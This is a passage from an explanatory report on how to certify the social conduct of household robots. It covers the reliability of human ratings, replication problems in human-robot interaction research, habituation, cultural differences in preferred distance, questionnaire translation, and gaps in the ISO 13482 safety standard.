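If the reliability of a single rater, r, were 0.3 (an illustrative value), 30 per cent of the variation in that rater's scores would be real and 70 per cent would be error. Averaging the scores of ten raters shrinks the error to 7 per cent of the original total while the real part stays at 30, so the reliability rises to 30 ÷ 37, or about 0.81. Reaching 0.9 takes 21 raters, so the last 11 add only 0.09, compared with 0.51 for the nine added to the first.

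Published ICCs for ratings of robot behaviour are often below 0.3. For *Mind Your Manners!* (2022), Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes generated 1,000 pictures of a simulated living room containing a robot and varying numbers of people, children and animals. Online raters scored how appropriate it would be for the robot to do various chores, from 1 ("very inappropriate") to 5 ("very appropriate"). The last column below shows the result of applying the Spearman-Brown formula to some of the ICCs from these ratings.

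| Action | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of raters | Raters needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mopping the floor around itself | 0.339 | 0.860 | 18 |
| Vacuuming around itself | 0.317 | 0.848 | 20 |
| Starting a conversation | 0.111 | 0.600 | 73 |
| Carrying drinks in a given direction | 0.042 | 0.346 | 206 |

Under the formula, the published averages are consistent with about 12 raters per picture, although Tjomsland and colleagues report 15. With either number, judging whether the robot should start talking requires a much larger panel than judging mopping.

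The ICC for drinks could be low even if people did not disagree strongly. Tjomsland and colleagues suggest that carrying such things is less intrusive and its appropriateness more ambiguous. If a robot carrying drinks is acceptable in nearly every scene, there is also little real variation between scenes, and even small differences of opinion between raters will outweigh it and lower the ICC. Adding a few scenes where the robot pushes between two people with a tray might raise the ICC with the same raters.

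### Runs and test sites

The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that the error in each rating is independent. That assumption fails if ten people rate the same recording. If the robot happened to hesitate on that run, all ten saw it, and averaging their scores will not remove its effect.

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed, divides the variation in ratings among its sources. In a made-up example, 30 per cent of the variation in single ratings comes from differences between robots, 25 per cent from raters, 10 per cent from runs, 15 per cent from test sites and 20 per cent from everything else, including raters' own inconsistency. For an average of several ratings, the tester divides each unwanted share by the number of raters, runs or sites, then calculates the robots' share of the new total.

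| Test plan | Reliability |
|---|---|
| One rater, one run, one site | 0.30 |
| Ten raters watching one run at one site | 0.50 |
| Ten raters at one site, each with a separate run | 0.59 |
| Five raters at each of two sites, each with a separate run | 0.70 |
| Ten raters, each with a separate run at a different site | 0.81 |

Only the last plan reaches the 0.81 that the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. With these shares, a single site could never exceed 0.67, however many people it recruited, so money would be better spent on a second site than on many extra participants.

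A real analysis would also separate the effects of combinations, such as one rater's dislike of one robot. To estimate how much each source contributes to the variation in ratings, researchers need to test several robots at more than one site, repeat the runs, and have some raters score recordings from every site. In a live test, each participant usually meets the robot on a different run, so the tester cannot tell a harsh rater from a bad run unless other people rate the recordings.

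If one site's raters are lenient, every robot tested there scores higher by about the same amount. The ranking of those robots stays the same, but a robot judged against a fixed pass mark could pass at the lenient site and fail at another.

Sites can also differ because they define a measurement differently. The stopping distances from Gao and colleagues include the robot's braking, whereas Koay, Syrdal and colleagues (2007), in *Living with Robots*, recorded the distance when the participant pressed the button. If a robot travelled ten centimetres after the button press, two sites using these methods would report distances ten centimetres apart for people with identical preferences.

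### Stopping distances and questionnaires

Most of the evidence on whether stopping distances are repeatable comes from studies of people approaching other people. Welsch, von Castell and Hecht (2019), in *The anisotropy of personal space*, had 24 participants do a stopping-distance task twice in one session. The correlation between the two attempts was 0.94 when participants walked up to a stranger and 0.85 when the stranger approached them. An earlier review by Leslie Hayduk put the typical figure at about 0.81.

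These correlations show that people who wanted more room than others the first time also did so the second time, but not that each person kept the same distance. Individual distances varied by 10 to 15 centimetres between attempts, and the average was 88 centimetres. Averages differ much more between the experiments that Welsch and colleagues cite, from about 35 centimetres to more than 120, and this is a much bigger problem for a certifier who wants to require a particular distance.

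Repeatability also declines with time, at least in on-screen tests. *Childhood maltreatment is linked to larger preferred interpersonal distances* describes a task in which people imagine being a figure that someone approaches. Two halves of the same test correlated at 0.95, but results 16 months apart correlated at 0.47 to 0.70. Some of the difference may reflect real changes in the distances people preferred.

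A distance measurement can be repeatable and still be wrong. *Personal Space Measurement* compared distances measured without people's knowledge with distances from role-play and paper tests. Measures of the same kind correlated with one another, but correlations between different kinds were negligible. Schweigert, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Knowing the Purpose of a Study on Personal Space Decreases Interpersonal Distance*, found that people who knew the experiment's purpose accepted shorter distances. That was a conference poster about distances between people, but it is a good reason for test sites to give all participants the same explanation.

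For questionnaires, researchers usually report Cronbach's alpha, as Gao and colleagues did for their five comfort questions. But alpha only measures how consistent the answers to different questions are on a single occasion. A resident could rate the robot low on all five questions on Monday because of a bad mood and high on all five on Tuesday, and alpha would be high on both days. A certifier should therefore ask for a retest with the same people and the same robot behaviour, a week or two apart, before relying on Godspeed or another standard questionnaire.

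### Why findings may not replicate

Certifiers also rely on published research to decide what to test, and some of that research may be wrong. In *Crisis Ahead?*, Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022) argue that user studies with robots share the weaknesses that led to failed replications in psychology, where one large project reproduced only 39 of 100 effects.

Small samples are the most obvious weakness. The median study had 37 participants in a meta-analysis of personal space around robots, 29 in one on children's trust in robots and 22 in one on robots at work. Most effects researchers look for are small to moderate, so experiments of this size will often miss them. An experiment that does find a small effect has probably overestimated it, because an accurate estimate would not have been statistically significant. Journals then prefer to publish the significant results.

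Testing many outcomes also makes false positives more likely. If a robot's new behaviour makes no difference and researchers run five independent tests at the usual 5 per cent significance level, they have a 23 per cent chance of at least one false positive. Leichtmann and colleagues also criticize missing statistical details, vague theories and questionnaires that nobody has properly validated. Studies are also hard to repeat because many robots are expensive prototypes that other laboratories cannot obtain.

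They describe four attempts at replication:

| What researchers repeated | Participants | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An experiment on people giving socially desirable answers to a computer, now with a humanoid robot | 107 | No significant effect |
| A team's own experiment, originally with 42 people | 140, 200 and 396 | Most of the original results did not recur in any of the three repeats |
| A reaction-time task shared with a robot, in Germany, the United States and Mexico | 47, 51 and 72 | A known psychological effect recurred, but two sites lost the data on how people perceived the robot |
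| An experiment with a real robot, now in virtual reality | 38 | Different results, though the sample was very small |

The second case is the most worrying because the same team repeated its own work with far more people, using the same robot in one of the repeats, and concluded that its main finding had been a false positive. The first and last cases changed the kind of machine or the setting, so the original results could be correct but apply more narrowly than people thought. Four attempts are too few to estimate how many findings would be replicated.

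*Reproducibility in Human-Robot Interaction* likewise describes the field as behind others in checking its results. The three-site test is a useful model for certification because the teams shared the hardware requirements, physical layout and analysis code, and calculated in advance how many participants they needed. A certifier's test sites would need to do the same.

### Getting used to a robot

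Even a perfectly reliable test on the first day may not predict how residents feel later, because people get used to a robot (habituation). A household robot may pass the same person in the hallway several times a day for years.

Koay and colleagues followed 12 university staff and students who each spent about eight hours with a robot over five weeks, in a house, under near-ordinary domestic conditions. The average stopping distance was 56.5 centimetres in the first week, 57 in the second and 51.4 in the fifth. This drop of about five centimetres is small compared with the differences between robots and between postures, and it fell just short of statistical significance (p < 0.066).

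The initial effect of the robot's appearance also seemed to fade. In the first week, a group of 33 people let mechanical-looking robots come closer than humanoid ones. Among the 12 who continued, the difference was not significant in the second or fifth week, though a real difference could easily go undetected with so few people.

People did not become more comfortable with everything the robot did as they got used to it. In the fifth week, when the robot kept approaching after they pressed the button, participants named talking to it as the most comfortable activity more often than a physical task at close range. They showed no such preference in the first week. They also seemed to want more control over the robot when something unexpected happened.

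In the longest of these studies, *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes*, de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2016) placed 70 robots in users' homes for up to six months and collected questionnaires and interviews at six points. Users' evaluations fell at first and rose later, so a tester who visited during the dip would have underestimated how people eventually felt. Later averages can also mislead, because they can rise when people who dislike a robot stop using it and drop out of the study.

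A few extra laboratory runs cannot replace weeks of using a robot at home. When Jafari and colleagues had people meet a robot five times in a row, comfort ratings stayed flat, with no evidence that people adapted.

For residents, a certifier should give more weight to the later score, since it covers most of their time with the robot. Several weeks of use is a reasonable minimum before taking that score, and the date should be fixed in advance so that the manufacturer can't pick the best week. The first-day score still matters for visitors, who may meet the robot only once, and for residents, who could take fright and fall before they get used to it. The robot should therefore also meet a basic standard on the first day. If a resident stops complaining, interviews can help determine whether they have become comfortable with the robot or have just given up.

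### Disagreement about what people want

Raters disagree partly because of errors, such as a careless click or a misread question, and partly because they want different things. An average rating doesn't distinguish between the two. Suppose five residents like the laundry robot's announcements and always give them 5, while another five dislike them and always give 2. Their average is 3.5, but ten undecided people who gave 2 or 5 at random would also average about 3.5.

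Averaging reduces the random error in the second group's ratings, but in the first group it hides disagreement between raters. Recruiting more people for the first group would make the average of 3.5 more precise, but it would not make that average a better description of anyone's experience.

A retest can distinguish the two groups, because people with settled preferences will repeat their scores. Such preferences seem to exist. On the first question, the four navigation raters' scores matched their own earlier scores more closely than they matched one another's. Jafari and colleagues found that the spread of comfort ratings stayed fairly stable over the five encounters, which they took as a sign of consistent individual differences.

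Someone who consistently gives a robot low scores may dislike how it behaves or may score everything harshly. The tester can check which by having each person rate a talkative and a quiet version of the robot. A harsh rater will mark both down, whereas someone who dislikes announcements will mark down only the talkative one.

Training raters increases agreement, but it can also suppress real differences between them. For the *Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset* (2025), three trained assistants labelled robots' social errors and successes in conversation. They followed written definitions, met several times to discuss difficult cases, and reached a kappa of 0.76. This approach works for deciding whether a robot interrupted someone, but it would be a poor way to find out whether residents mind, because the training teaches raters to give the same answer.

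Averaging ratings across people can create a pattern that no individual shows. When Welsch and colleagues averaged discomfort across all participants, it seemed to stay low between about 85 and 100 centimetres. But each person's discomfort rose as soon as the distance differed from their own ideal, which varied from person to person. A certifier who relied on the average would have expected people to tolerate an intrusion that bothered many of them.

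To preserve these differences, a tester has to record who gave each rating and collect several from each person. *StARS* (2026) uses two such datasets, averaging about 21 and about 773 ratings per person, to predict what a particular person will find appropriate. A certifier could use such records to report the share of people who consistently reject a behaviour as well as the average rating. If residents disagree about spoken announcements, it would make more sense to test whether each resident can turn them off and whether the robot remembers that choice than to look for a volume that satisfies the average person.

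## Whether measures carry over between cultures

Neighbours may disagree about whether they like a robot's spoken announcements. A manufacturer that sells the laundry robot in many countries could face wider disagreements, and the robot's test scores could also mean different things in different languages. These problems need different solutions. People in Romania and Argentina may want different amounts of room, but distance is measured the same way in both countries, so a certifier can keep the measurement and change the required distance. A questionnaire is harder to use abroad because translation may change the meaning of its questions.

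Some measures of behaviour also carry over poorly between cultures. Visitors in Qatar thanked a robot receptionist called Hala less often than visitors in the United States did. If a tester counted thank-yous as a sign of satisfaction, the same robot could score lower in Qatar even if people there liked it just as much.

### Preferred distances in 42 countries

*Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 8,943 people in 42 countries on how much distance they prefer to keep from other people, not robots. Participants saw two drawn figures at the ends of a scale from 0 to 220 centimetres. They imagined being one of the figures and marked how close a stranger, an acquaintance and someone close to them could each come while they still felt comfortable talking. The task depends little on language, so it is easier to repeat in other countries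 than a questionnaire.

The answers differed significantly between countries. Romanians wanted the most room from strangers, according to MinnPost's *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person* (2017). The Independent's *How personal space boundaries vary in different countries* calls Argentinians the most "touchy-feely" nation. Only 56 Romanians took part, so Romania's exact rank is uncertain.

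Sorokowska and colleagues give overall average distances of 135 centimetres for strangers, 92 for acquaintances and 32 for close people. A certifier should be wary of using these as targets, because they match the intercepts of the statistical model and so may describe a hypothetical country where the temperature and every other factor in the model are zero.

The ranking of countries also changes with how well people know each other. Romanians were among those who stood closest to people they knew well. In the model, people in a country 20 degrees warmer would let strangers stand about 16 centimetres closer, but would keep close friends and partners about 25 centimetres farther away. To set a distance from these data, a certifier would have to decide whether a household robot is more like a stranger or a family member, and the answer might change after people have lived with the robot for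 a few months.

The British Psychological Society points out that these are distances people think they would prefer, not distances they kept. The question was also about a conversation, whereas the laundry robot mostly passes people without talking. Stated preferences can also shift quickly, and the distances people said they preferred grew by about half worldwide during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Experiments with robots

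Eresha, Häring and colleagues looked for similar differences between 12 Arab and 12 German participants in *Investigating the influence of culture on proxemic behaviors for humanoid robots* (2013). Each participant placed a 56-centimetre-tall humanoid robot near another one, as if all three were about to talk, and then chose where to stand. The Arab participants stood an average of 66 centimetres from the robots and the German participants 86, a statistically significant difference.

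The direction of the difference fits earlier research on people, but the distances do not carry over to robots. Eresha and colleagues cite an ideal distance of 23 to 25 centimetres for a conversation between two Arabs, but their Arab participants kept much farther from the small robots. The two groups did not differ in how far apart they placed the robots, leaving about 40 centimetres when the robots were talking to each other and about 60 when the participant joined in.

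In a second experiment, mostly with the same people, two robots walked up to each participant and stopped 65 or 85 centimetres away. Both groups split evenly between the two distances, and about half the participants hadn't noticed that the distance changed. Of the 12 who noticed and had a preference, nine chose the distance their group had kept earlier. A result at least that lopsided would happen by chance about 7 per cent of the time, and the researchers looked at these 12 separately only after the main comparison had found no difference between the groups. The robots also spoke gibberish and sometimes looked away at the wrong moment, and two German participants thought the robots were planning to attack.

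Joosse and others studied in 2014 how a robot should approach a group. *Social Robots on a Global Stage* (Lim, Rooksby and Cross, 2020) reports that 86 Americans, 66 Argentinians and 29 Chinese people judged videos of a virtual robot. Participants preferred the robot to stay out of people's intimate space. The Chinese participants accepted closer approaches than the Americans did, while the Argentinians' ratings were more like the Americans'.

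This result is evidence against using older theories about people to predict how they respond to robots. Hall divided the world into "contact" cultures, including Latin America, and "noncontact" ones, including Asia and North America, which suggests that the Argentinians would accept a closer robot than the Chinese or Americans would. But the Chinese sample was small, and the Americans averaged 43 years old compared with 30 for the Chinese, so nationality may not explain the whole difference.

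The evidence on politeness is more limited. Salem, Ziadee and Sakr (2013) found that the context of an interaction affected people's perceptions of a robot more than its politeness did. The same team then studied Arabic and English speakers in *Marhaba, how may i help you?* (2014) and found that politeness made the robot more likeable. This supports using polite speech but doesn't establish that the same words sound equally polite in both languages.

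Eresha and colleagues also describe an experiment by Rau and others on how directly a robot should make recommendations. Chinese participants found the robot more likeable and trustworthy when it was indirect, while Germans were less likely to accept its recommendations. A certifier who is unsure how far a robot should stay from people can ask for a little more distance, but neither a direct nor an indirect style is a similarly cautious choice.

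Lim and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of culture and robots and warned that low statistical power and inconsistent methods make the findings hard to generalise. With 12 people in each group, an experiment would detect a difference of half a standard deviation only about one time in five. The similar robot spacing in the Arab and German groups is therefore weak evidence that the two cultures agree.

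### What a translated question measures

Suppose a questionnaire asks whether the laundry robot is "friendly", and a translator picks a word that means "like a friend". A resident could find the robot pleasant and still give it 2 out of 5, because she doesn't think of a machine as a friend. Ratings like hers would lower the average score in her country even though the robot had behaved just as well there.

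Psychologists can describe an answer with a simple equation:

Score = a + b × opinion + error

The opinion is what the person really thinks about the quality being measured, such as the robot's warmth. The answer starts from the level a, and b is how strongly it responds to that opinion. Measurement invariance has several levels, depending on how much of this relationship is the same across groups.

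| Level | What has to match | What a tester can then compare | How "friendly" could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong together | The general structure of people's judgements | It goes with "kind" in one language and with "talkative" in the other |
| Metric | The structure and b | How much better one robot is than another | The same improvement raises the answer by a full point in one language and half a point in the other |
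| Scalar | The structure, b and a | Average scores in different countries | People with the same opinion answer half a point lower in one language |

A shared pass mark needs scalar invariance. If a person's answer equals a + b × their opinion, plus some error, this means that a and b must be the same in each language. Suppose a and b are both 1 in English, so an opinion of 3 produces an answer of 4 on average. If a is only 0.5 in the translation and b is still 1, the same opinion produces 3.5. A pass mark of 4 would then require an average opinion of 3 from people answering in English and 3.5 from people answering the translation. The tester could still compare how much a software update improved opinions of the robot in each country, because b is the same.

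To test for invariance, researchers give the questionnaire to large groups in each country and fit the equation to their answers. They then require b to be the same in every group, then a as well, and check after each step whether the equation fits much worse. The test needs several questions about the same quality, so it wouldn't work for the single question about consideration on the hallway protocol sheet.

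The common robot questionnaires offer little assurance that they carry over between cultures. The HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024) rates Godspeed at 23 per cent against its guidelines for developing a questionnaire. *The Godspeed Questionnaire Series* explains that individual researchers sent in many of the translations, and one person contributed both the Dutch and the Chinese versions. These translations are useful, but even an accurate translation can shift people's answers. Published tests of Godspeed's invariance across several countries are hard to find, although someone may have run one.

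The Robotic Social Attributes Scale drew on research into how people judge one another's warmth and competence. Psychologists tested a questionnaire that rates people on those two qualities in eight countries. Its measure of warmth carried over well, but its measure of competence depended more on culture. The same could be true when people rate robots, but nobody should assume so without testing it.

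Talik (2025) ran a test of this kind on a questionnaire about attitudes to AI, with Polish, British and American participants. The questions had the same structure in all three countries and reached partial metric invariance, but not scalar invariance. Sarda Gou, Marchesi and colleagues (2026), in *The Awareness Attribution Scale*, validated an Italian version of a questionnaire about how aware people think a robot is. Validating a translation in one country can show that people there answer consistently, but researchers need a comparison with another group to show that an Italian 4 equals a 4 elsewhere.

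Some social psychologists think researchers apply invariance standards too strictly when comparing societies. The standards grew out of concern for fairness in high-stakes decisions about individuals. These critics would rather check whether a questionnaire relates to other measures as expected in each country. Their argument is reasonable for research, but certification is also a high-stakes decision, and a half-point shift in scores caused by translation could decide whether a robot passes.

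Learned metrics have the same problem because they depend on who rated the robot's behavior. The dataset behind SN26 records each rater's country, age and gender, so it could be used to compare countries once it is large enough, but 22 people are far too few. If most raters in a larger dataset came from one country, screening out those who differ from the average might exclude people from another country for holding a view that is common there. Trepella and colleagues' raters all came from Italy, Spain and France, so their ratings cannot show how well the results would hold elsewhere.

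### The same robot in two countries

Suppose the minimum distance people want from a passing robot averages 0.9 metres in country A and 1.2 metres in country B, and that preferences in both countries are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.25 metres. A passing distance of 1.0 metre is 0.4 standard deviations above the average in A and 0.8 below it in B, so it is enough for about 66 per cent of people in A and 21 per cent in B.

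| Distance the robot keeps | People satisfied in A | People satisfied in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 m | 21% | 2% |
| 1.00 m | 66% | 21% |
| 1.22 m | 90% | 53% |
| 1.52 m | 99% | 90% |

The same measure can be used in both countries, but each needs its own threshold. A limit of 1.22 metres satisfies nine in ten people in country A but would leave almost half the people in country B feeling crowded.

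The averages also make people in the two countries seem more different than they are. About 95 per cent of people in A prefer a distance between 0.4 and 1.4 metres, a range more than three times as wide as the gap between the averages. If a tester picked one person at random from each country, the person from A would want more room than the person from B about one time in five. If the two populations were the same size, nationality would account for only about a quarter of the variation in preferred distance.

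### Differences within a country

Groups within a country can differ from each other as much as A differs from B. Suppose half the people in A are relaxed about robots and want them to stay 0.75 metres away on average, while the other half are wary and want 1.05 metres. If the standard deviation within each half is 0.2 metres, a robot passing at 1.0 metre satisfies about 65 per cent of the country overall, but 89 per cent of the relaxed people and 40 per cent of the wary ones.

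In an experiment by Eresha and colleagues, a person's attitude to robots was a better guide to the distance they preferred than their culture was. Before the robots approached, participants answered a questionnaire about negative attitudes to robots. Those who went on to prefer the closer robots had averaged 2.75, and those who preferred the more distant ones 3.68. The Arab and German averages were almost identical, at 3.19 and 3.25.

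In an experiment that Eresha and colleagues also describe, Takayama and Pantofaru found that owning a pet and having experience with robots could influence how close people wanted a robot to be.

On average, age and gender have smaller effects on distance. In the 42-country survey, women wanted about 4 centimetres more room from strangers than men did, and an age difference of 50 years added about 4 centimetres to the distance people wanted from acquaintances. The gender gap was larger in some countries, including Switzerland, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia, so a national limit might suit men there better than women.

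Strait, Briggs and Scheutz, in *Gender, more so than Age, Modulates Positive Perceptions of Language-Based Human-Robot Interactions*, found that gender affected responses to a robot's polite speech more than age did. But in *Politeness in Human–Robot Interaction*, older and younger adults differed in how much they trusted the politest robot. Both results are a reason not to rely on university students, whom researchers often recruit because they are nearby.

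Disability can change what counts as considerate behavior from a robot, for practical reasons that don't depend on the country a person lives in. A resident with a walking frame takes up more of the hallway and cannot easily step aside. A blind resident may need to hear the robot coming, although the same sound would annoy someone else.

National borders are also a crude way to sort cultures. *Exploring the influence of culture and gender on older adults' perception* (Kumar, Halloun and colleagues, 2022) compared how Jewish and Arab older adults in Israel responded to polite robots. A single limit for Israel would treat these two groups as one. *Understanding Cultural Preferences for Social Robots* (2021) surveyed 794 people in Germany, Egypt, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and found that preferences differed even between countries with similar cultural backgrounds, so the "Arab" distance of 66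 centimetres might not hold in all three Arab countries.

### One limit, many limits or a test of adaptation

A single strict limit is the easiest rule to apply. In the invented example, 1.52 metres would satisfy at least 90 per cent of people in both countries. But even if that distance is measured between centres, the hallway would have to be just over two metres wide. In country A, the robot would often wait or take a detour for people who would have been happy to let it pass. A strict limit also doesn't help decide how direct a robot should be.

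National limits of 1.22 metres in A and 1.52 metres in B would fit the averages better. They would still give one person in ten in each country less space than they want, and someone who moved from B to A would have only about an even chance of getting enough. Certifiers would also need distances measured with robots in every market, and would have to repeat the measurements as people got used to the robots. Nobody has collected such data on the scale of the 42-country survey.

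The certifier could instead test whether the robot does what each resident asks. In a room with plenty of space, a tester might tell it to keep 0.8 metres away, then 1.2, then 1.6, and record how close it comes each time. Two residents could then ask for different distances and walk past together, and the robot should keep the larger distance. In a hallway too narrow for either request, it should wait or ask before passing. To test speech, the tester could ask for no announcements in the evening, then give the robot a finished load of laundry at nine o'clock to see whether it stays quiet.

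A test of whether the robot keeps the distance a person asks for carries over between countries better than a rating does. The gap between the requested and actual distance means the same thing everywhere, and there are no words like "friendly" to translate. The robot does have to understand the request in the local language, and it should have a button for people who can't speak to it.

Adaptation also has weaknesses. Many people never change a default setting, and visitors and small children may have no chance to. People may also struggle to name a distance, since about half of the participants in the second Arab-German experiment did not notice a change of 20 centimetres. Commands such as "closer" and "farther away" would be easier to use than a number.

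The robot therefore still needs a default distance, and local ratings are a better basis for it than a worldwide average. I would combine that default with the adaptation test, because a default can fit only the typical resident, and the person who most needs extra room may be the least typical in the house. When a visitor comes in, the robot should return to the default instead of using the distance the owner has chosen.

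## What robot safety standards require today

A tester could try a local default distance and an adaptation test without anyone's approval, but a manufacturer would have little reason to submit its robot unless a standard, a law or a large customer required the result. The standards manufacturers follow today deal mainly with injury, and research has the same emphasis. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, while fewer dealt with standards or with social and ethical questions.

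### From a requirement to a certificate

Certification requires a standard that sets a requirement, a test method that produces a result, and a body that attests that the result meets the requirement. Different organisations usually handle these parts. For example, a committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) might write the standard, a laboratory run the test, and a certification company issue the certificate. Manufacturers can often declare conformity themselves instead, which is cheaper but gives buyers less assurance.

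ISO standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and a robot can conform without following the recommendations. Suppose a robot keeps going after a resident tells it to stop. It would not conform if the standard stated that it "shall" stop, but it could still be certified if the standard used "should" instead.

Safety standards are voluntary, but manufacturers have to comply once customers or regulators demand certification, explains Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, in ZDNet Korea's *Humanoid Safety Standards in the Making*. South Korea's workplace rules, for example, normally require a fence around an industrial robot, but an employer can do without one if the robot meets a Korean or international safety standard. In ZDNet Korea's *What If a Humanoid Robot Causes an Accident at Work?*, the legal adviser Park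 Ji-hoon points out that humanoids have no settled standard of this kind for their makers to certify against.

### The force on a trapped hand

The contact limits for collaborative robots, which work beside people without a fence, are an example of a complete pass-fail requirement. ISO published them in 2016 in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, which gives maximum forces and pressures for different parts of the body. If a robot traps someone's hand against a table, the sustained force must not exceed 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms. The limit is twice as high for a brief bump that leaves the hand free to move away.

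The tester puts an instrument where the hand would be. Under a soft pad, it has a force sensor and a spring with a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, so it gives way roughly as a hand would. The robot makes its normal movement into the instrument, which records the force over time. The first half-second counts as the bump, and the lower limit applies after that. The robot passes this part of the test if the force settles at 120 newtons and fails if it settles at 160.

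| Part of the test | Trapped hand | Crowding in a hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 140 newtons of sustained force | None agreed |
| Instrument | Force sensor with a spring and pad | Cameras that track positions |
| Procedure | The robot moves into the instrument as it would at work | Many published scenarios, none of them required |
| Decision | Fail above the limit | Left to the tester |

Measuring distance is no harder than measuring force, but the hallway test is incomplete because no standards committee has agreed on which encounter to test or how much room the robot must leave. Measuring anything beyond distance also requires real people, because a spring cannot reproduce a resident's startled reaction.

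The contact limits are partly based on what people reported. For the pressure values, researchers in Mainz pressed a probe against 100 healthy adults until each said it had begun to hurt. Pain is as subjective as discomfort, yet an engineer can now check a robot against these values without asking anyone whether it hurts. A limit on crowding could also start from people's reports, but one figure for each part of the body would not be enough, because the distance people want varies with the robot's posture and the situation.

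A contact test result applies only to the use that was tested. An arm that passes the test while holding a sponge could fail it while holding a screwdriver, because the screwdriver's tip concentrates the force on a small area. The 2025 revision of the industrial robot standards reflects this by dropping references to "collaborative modes" and having manufacturers assess each application. The same reasoning applies to social behavior, since a robot that moves past people politely with empty hands may crowd them when it carries a wide basket.

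ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers industrial applications, so it would not apply to the laundry robot, even though a resident's hand can be injured at least as easily as a factory worker's.

### Personal care robots

ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), is the standard that would apply. It covers mobile servant robots, such as the laundry robot, and robots that physically assist or carry people. It describes hazards and requires manufacturers to remove them or reduce the risk to an acceptable level. It does not give a full set of numerical limits, even for collisions. ISO warned that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits existed at the time of publication.

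Several of the hazards are closely related to social conduct. The contents pages of the 2014 edition and the 2024 draft of its replacement show roughly how much space each of these hazards gets.

| Hazard | 2014 edition | 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Stress, posture and usage | About 1 page | About 2 pages |
| The robot's motion, including collisions and falls | About 8 pages | About 8 pages |
| Autonomous decisions and actions | About 1 page | About 1 page |
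| People being unaware of the robot | Less than 1 page | About 1 page |

The draft's posture heading covers physical strain, such as a resident having to stoop because the laundry robot holds the basket too low. Mental stress has a separate heading and could include being frightened by a robot that swerves at the last moment. A robot that rolls up silently behind someone is an example of the last hazard in the table. A manufacturer could add a quiet sound or a light, though the sound might annoy a resident who is trying to sleep.

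The standard also covers unexpected movement, but mainly in the machinery-engineering sense of unexpected start-up, such as a robot that begins to move when the power comes back while someone is reaching behind it. It has a section on starting and restarting, and it refers to a separate ISO standard on preventing unexpected start-up. A sudden change of direction by a robot that is already moving is closer to the hazards of motion and of wrong decisions.

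ISO has published test methods to go with the standard, but it lets manufacturers choose the tests and their settings based on their own assessment of the robot's risks, and they may decide that other tests are acceptable. This is reasonable for a standard that covers both exoskeletons and servant robots, but it would work badly for comparing social conduct. One manufacturer might judge that startling people is a serious risk and test for it with older volunteers, another might judge it minor and not test for it at all, and both robots could be certified to the same standard.

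The standard also relies partly on information for users. A consumer leaflet from BSI, the British standards body, lists clear markings, safety warnings and a detailed manual among a manufacturer's duties. These help the resident who bought the robot, but a visitor will not have read the manual.

### The revision of ISO 13482

Work on the replacement began in November 2021, according to the project page of DIN, the German standards body. National bodies voted on a draft between August and November 2024, and ISO registered the final draft for formal approval on 24 July 2025. In June 2026, ISO still listed it as in the approval phase, so the 2014 edition remained the current standard.

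ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), the draft that national bodies voted on, widens the scope from personal care robots to service robots in homes and businesses. None of the main changes it lists concerns how a robot behaves toward the people around it. The draft has a new structure, drops the clauses on robots that carry people, covers wearable robots more fully, and adds clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and lifts.

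The 2024 draft includes headings for verification and validation under both autonomous decisions and people's awareness of the robot. A manufacturer would therefore have to check its measures in some way, but the check wouldn't have to involve people's reactions. An engineer could confirm that a warning light works without finding out whether a resident notices it while carrying a tray. The draft also gives worked examples of evaluating braking distance and a robot's entry into a lift, but these are in informative annexes, which offer guidance and add no requirements.

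The draft's scope is "limited primarily to human safety", which would exclude most rude behavior, such as a laundry robot interrupting every phone call, because it injures no one. There are good reasons for this limit. A manufacturer should not be able to offset weak brakes with polite behavior, and a long list of courtesies could distract inspectors from serious hazards. But these reasons do not apply to behavior that leads to injury, such as a late swerve that makes someone jump back and fall.

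### Published criticisms

Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard (2021), in *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces*, argue that the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders. They think it implicitly assumes that public places have the same hazards as homes and offices, and they name three differences: crowds, social norms and rules of proxemics, and people's misbehaviour. They suggest either filling the gaps or writing a new standard.

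Salvini and colleagues treat social norms as a matter of safety. If a delivery robot passes on the side that local pedestrians do not use, someone coming the other way might step off the pavement to avoid it and into the path of a bicycle. The robot would have caused the accident by breaking a convention, even though its brakes and sensors would pass a test.

However, their contrast between public places and homes may be too sharp. A family party can crowd a living room, and a toddler may sit on the robot or push a toy into its wheels. Misuse also happens away from the public, as when the Danish porters, who were employees, poured food into hospital robots in a basement. A household standard would therefore also need to cover bystanders and misuse.

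Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, criticises the revision in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). He accepts that ISO 13482 and its related guidance recognise hazards that don't involve contact, such as unpredictable behaviour and wrong decisions. But he says ISO sets no binding criteria, test methods or means of enforcement for hazards that arise from how a person and a robot affect each other.

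His reasoning starts from the fact that the robot and the person influence each other. When the laundry robot slows down, the resident may take this as an invitation to go first. Her step forward changes what the robot's sensors detect, so it stops, and she stops too because she now thinks it is about to move. Neither has done anything dangerous, but they are blocking each other in the hallway. A tester would miss this by studying only the robot's speed and braking, or by using a dummy that walks at a constant pace.

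Lee also rejects the usual engineering remedy of restricting where and with whom a robot may operate. A factory can control its workspace and train its staff, but a home contains children, visitors, pets and clutter, which he regards as normal conditions for a household robot. A robot that was safe only with healthy adults in a tidy room would be of little use.

Lee also objects that someone has to decide whose behaviour counts as normal. A robot that leaves enough time for a 30-year-old to step aside may rush someone with a walking frame. He argues that older adults, often the main intended users, have no systematic role in the working groups that write the standard.

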